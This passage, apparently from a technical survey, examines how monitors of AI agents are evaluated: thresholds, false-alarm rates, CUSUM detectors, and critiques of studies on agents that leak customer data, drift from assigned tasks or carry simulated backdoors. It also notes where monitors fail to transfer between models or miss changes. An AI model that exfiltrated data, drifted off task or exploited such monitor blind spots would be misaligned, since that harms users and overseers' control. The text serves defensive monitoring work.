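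The monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures when it used a strict threshold on just one of its signals, how often the agent repeats a cycle. The paper suggests this setting for automatic resets, where a false alarm is harmful. A reviewer choosing which runs to read might prefer the first setting. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold helps users choose a suitable setting for either purpose.

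AUC summarises the whole ROC curve, but most of that curve covers false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. That is how Dubey's monitor could have a fair AUC on a public collection of agent runs and still miss nearly all the failures at its 5% threshold. For a detector that runs continuously, a plot of detection delay against average run length is more useful.

The average detection delay can also mislead, because it leaves out missed changes. Suppose detector A catches 40 of 100 changes after an average of 5 steps. Detector B catches the same 40 equally fast and another 50 after an average of 18 steps. B's average delay is about 12 steps, so B looks slower although it is better. The operator can avoid this by reporting the share of all changes detected within 5, 10 and 20 steps.

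### An early warning built into the scenario

The order in which injected changes happen can decide which detector looks better. Three researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated a group of agents whose decisions fall into eight categories, one of them prohibited. They compared two monitors, each of which saw 400 decisions per step. One counted prohibited decisions. The other computed

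$$M_2 = 1 - \mathrm{JS}(P_{\text{observed}}, P_{\text{expected}}),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. $M_2$ is 1 when the observed proportions match the expected ones, and falls as they separate.

In each episode with drift, the agents first changed how often they chose the seven permitted categories for 70 steps. The prohibited share then started to rise, and a violation began when it reached 10%. The researchers ran 200 episodes, alternating clean and drifting ones, and set both thresholds so that at most 5% of clean episodes raised an alarm. The distributional indicator $M_2$ warned of the violation a median of 65 steps in advance, compared with 12 for the outcome monitor.

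The matched false-alarm rates make the comparison fair for this scenario. But the outcome monitor had nothing to detect during the first 70 steps, so most of the 53-step difference comes from how long the researchers made that period. If prohibited decisions had risen without any earlier change, simply counting them might well have raised the first alarm, because a divergence over all categories responds weakly to a change in a rare one. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues claim only that $M_2$ can warn earlier when permitted behaviour shifts first. They built the scenario to show this, and both monitors eventually separated clean from drifting episodes perfectly. They want to compare $M_2$ with simpler methods, including CUSUM, on real agents.

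### Predicting violations from the type of task

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses "drift" to mean a series of individually harmless actions that adds up to a violation. An agent might read customer records, save them to a file and email the file outside the company. The paper's monitor predicts whether a run will reach a violation within the next few steps. It doesn't test whether the agent has changed from a baseline, so an agent that had always leaked data would also trigger it.

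Claude Sonnet worked on 40 tasks in a simulated environment, producing 357 runs that averaged 8.3 steps. Each step received one of five labels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The label depended on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Fixed rules labelled 85% of steps, and a language model labelled the rest.

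The monitor treats these labels as a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current label. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated them by counting transitions in 285 training runs. From "mild", an agent moved straight to a violation 13% of the time, stayed at "mild" 74% of the time, and moved to "elevated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance that a mild run reaches a violation within two steps is therefore

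$$0.13 + 0.74 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times 0.07 \approx 0.24.$$

Repeating the calculation gives 46% within five steps. The final monitor uses separate probabilities for four types of task and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold.

On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%), with an average warning of 3.7 steps. The 95% intervals are 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false positives. The best language-model judge tested caught 57.9% of violations and flagged 47.1% of safe runs, but the judges didn't have the monitor's statistics for each type of task, which are extremely informative here.

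| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would catch 180 of the 186 violations and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs. In a test set with a fifth of the runs of each type, it would catch 36 of 38 violations and flag 4 of 34 safe runs, exactly matching the monitor's results. The monitor may not have flagged the same runs, but these totals provide no evidence that following the agent's actions improved detection. Dhodapkar and Pishori didn't include this rule among their baselines.

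The labels also cannot show whether an agent removed private details before sending an email, so some "violations" may have been harmless. The test probably included tasks that the monitor had already seen in training, because each task ran several times and the runs were not split by task. Dhodapkar and Pishori also collected 19 runs with Claude Haiku on some of the same tasks and found similar violation rates, but this did not test the monitor's detection rate on a second model.

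### Rules that failed on other models

Ali Şenol of Tarsus University in Turkey included transfer between models in the plan for *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. Şenol gave each of three models 30 dialogues of 100 turns. In each dialogue the model had to track something like a budget or a warehouse's stock, and every turn had an exact correct answer. The questions became harder or easier at scheduled points in 18 of the dialogues and stayed at one level of difficulty in the other 12.

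With the full conversation history, accuracy collapsed even in the steady dialogues, so Şenol also ran a version in which a program supplied the correct current state at every turn. This removed the collapse and left the scheduled changes for the detectors to find. Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. A change counted as detected if the alarm came within 33 turns.

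A CUSUM on recent accuracy caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. Another rule monitored logical coherence, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. On Llama, it raised alarms in 11 of the 18 drifting dialogues but also in 6 of the 12 steady ones. On Gemma, it raised alarms in 16 drifting dialogues and 3 steady ones.

The monitor failed partly because it averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. In 12 of the 18 drifting dialogues, the first change came at turn 34. In a later audit, Şenol replaced the averages with a CUSUM on the raw values and used turns 1 to 30 as a fixed baseline. With thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, the accuracy version caught 14 of 18 drifting dialogues on Llama and 15 of 18 on Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 steady dialogues, far above the 5% target. The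 coherence version caught only 5 drifting dialogues on Llama and 8 on Gemma, usually later than the accuracy version. An operator rarely knows the correct answer to every live request, so the weaker coherence result is closer to what a deployed monitor could achieve.

The audit is less conclusive than the original test because Şenol designed it after seeing the results. It was still useful because it distinguished a blind spot in the monitor from the problem of transfer. Şenol also found that the study's version of ADWIN had never raised an alarm because its code left out part of the formula. Correcting the code didn't change the conclusions, but operators should confirm that a detector can raise an alarm before treating a lack of alarms as a finding.

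A calculation beforehand can show whether a test has any chance of success. Suppose a monitor averages correct and incorrect answers over $W$ turns of $m$ dialogues. To detect a fall in accuracy from $p_0$ to $p_1$ with probability $\beta$, at a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$, the fall must be at least

$$\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

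where $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. The formula assumes independent answers and a single check. With normal accuracy of 80%, 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points for one dialogue and 10 for six.

Live monitoring checks repeatedly, which makes detection harder. In Şenol's simulations of the actual detectors, a fall had to be about 50 points to be detected in a single dialogue, but the scheduled changes were only 10 to 30 points. Pooling six dialogues reduced the detectable fall to 20 points. On the real data, pooling let the accuracy CUSUM catch all three types of scheduled change on both models. However, it left only two steady groups per model for checking false alarms, and the detector raised a false alarm on one of Gemma's.

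A bigger test of transfer gave even worse results. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 runs from agents on six models, half of them with a simulated backdoor. Detectors trained on one model averaged 92.7% accuracy on that model and 49.2% on the other five, no better than guessing. Timing measures differed greatly between models, while the order of actions was more stable. When Sanna trained on all six models and included the model's identity as an input, accuracy was 90.6%. That supports recalibrating for each known model, but it doesn't show that the detector would work on a model outside its training data.

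The injected backdoors may also have been unusually easy to detect on the original model. Sanna required at least two of the 51 features in each backdoored run to lie more than one standard deviation from the normal mean. This is a weak check on the size of a change, because about 16 features of an ordinary run would lie that far from the mean if the features were normally distributed.

Some detectors do transfer to new agents. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, trained a language model to read agents' full records and find problems such as ignored errors. It still outperformed untrained detectors on agents running gpt-oss-20B when they left that model's runs out of the training data. Training on several other models may have helped. However, the agents all used the same software and benchmark tasks, so the test covered only a change of model.

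### Comparing monitors at their default settings

Testing several monitors on the same data removes one source of unfairness, but their thresholds can still make the comparison unfair. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested four existing monitors and their own, RGE, on 248 recorded runs. Of these, 80 were benign, 81 showed the agent moving away from its assigned task, and the rest contained subtler failures, such as needless extra work after the task was complete. The table gives averages over three types of task and three language models, with R-Judge tested on two context lengths.

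| Monitor | F1 on runs with drift | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 0% | 0.9% |
| R-Judge, one step | 28.6% | 0.9% |
| R-Judge, three steps | 32.3% | 0.4% |
| AgentAuditor | 29.5% | 0.4% |
| MAS-Shield | 66.0% | 96.6% |
| RGE | 86.2% | 0.9% |

MAS-Shield flagged nearly every benign run, although it appears clearly better than the other three existing monitors. With 81 drifting and 80 benign runs, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 67%. The comparison also used each monitor's default settings instead of matching false-positive rates, which He et al. acknowledge limits what it can show about causes. The table therefore isn't a fair ranking of the methods.

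RGE's lead over R-Judge and AgentAuditor is more convincing, because all three detectors have false-alarm rates below 1%. But each was measured at only one false-alarm rate, which doesn't show how they would compare at 5%. He et al. also built the drifting runs around the three things RGE measures, which are the agent's role, goal and evidence. AgentSpec ran with three rules against actions such as deleting files, which have little to do with that kind of drift.

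R-Judge and AgentAuditor output only "safe" or "unsafe", so they have no numerical threshold to adjust. To compare either one with a detector that has a threshold, an operator can adjust that threshold until both flag the same share of benign runs, then compare their detection rates.

### When to recalibrate

A test result applies to the agent, tools and traffic that the operator tested. The table lists checks for the most common changes.

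| What changed | What can go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Normal scores move, causing false alarms or hiding real changes | Run clean tasks on the new version and repeat the injected changes |
| Tools or logging | A renamed tool or missing field leaves a counter at zero | Perform each monitored action in a test environment and confirm that the detector counts it |
| Traffic | A new mix of tasks moves the average | Compare the mix, and the scores for each task, with the reference period |

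Operators can detect unannounced changes by counting alarms. If an operator expects one false alarm a week, five or more in a week would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, and five weeks without any about 0.7% of the time. The operator should investigate in either case. A long period without alarms may mean that the score no longer responds to anything.

When a detector raises an alarm, the operator should find the cause before recalibrating, because otherwise the new baseline could include the fault. They should also keep the old baseline for comparison and test the new threshold on clean data that was not used to set it. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) proposes, as a goal for future research, writing such rules into the monitor's specification, so that each type of drift event leads to a defined containment action and new test evidence. Until such tools exist, an operator can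 put the same requirements in the release checklist and limit what the agent may do until the new tests are complete.
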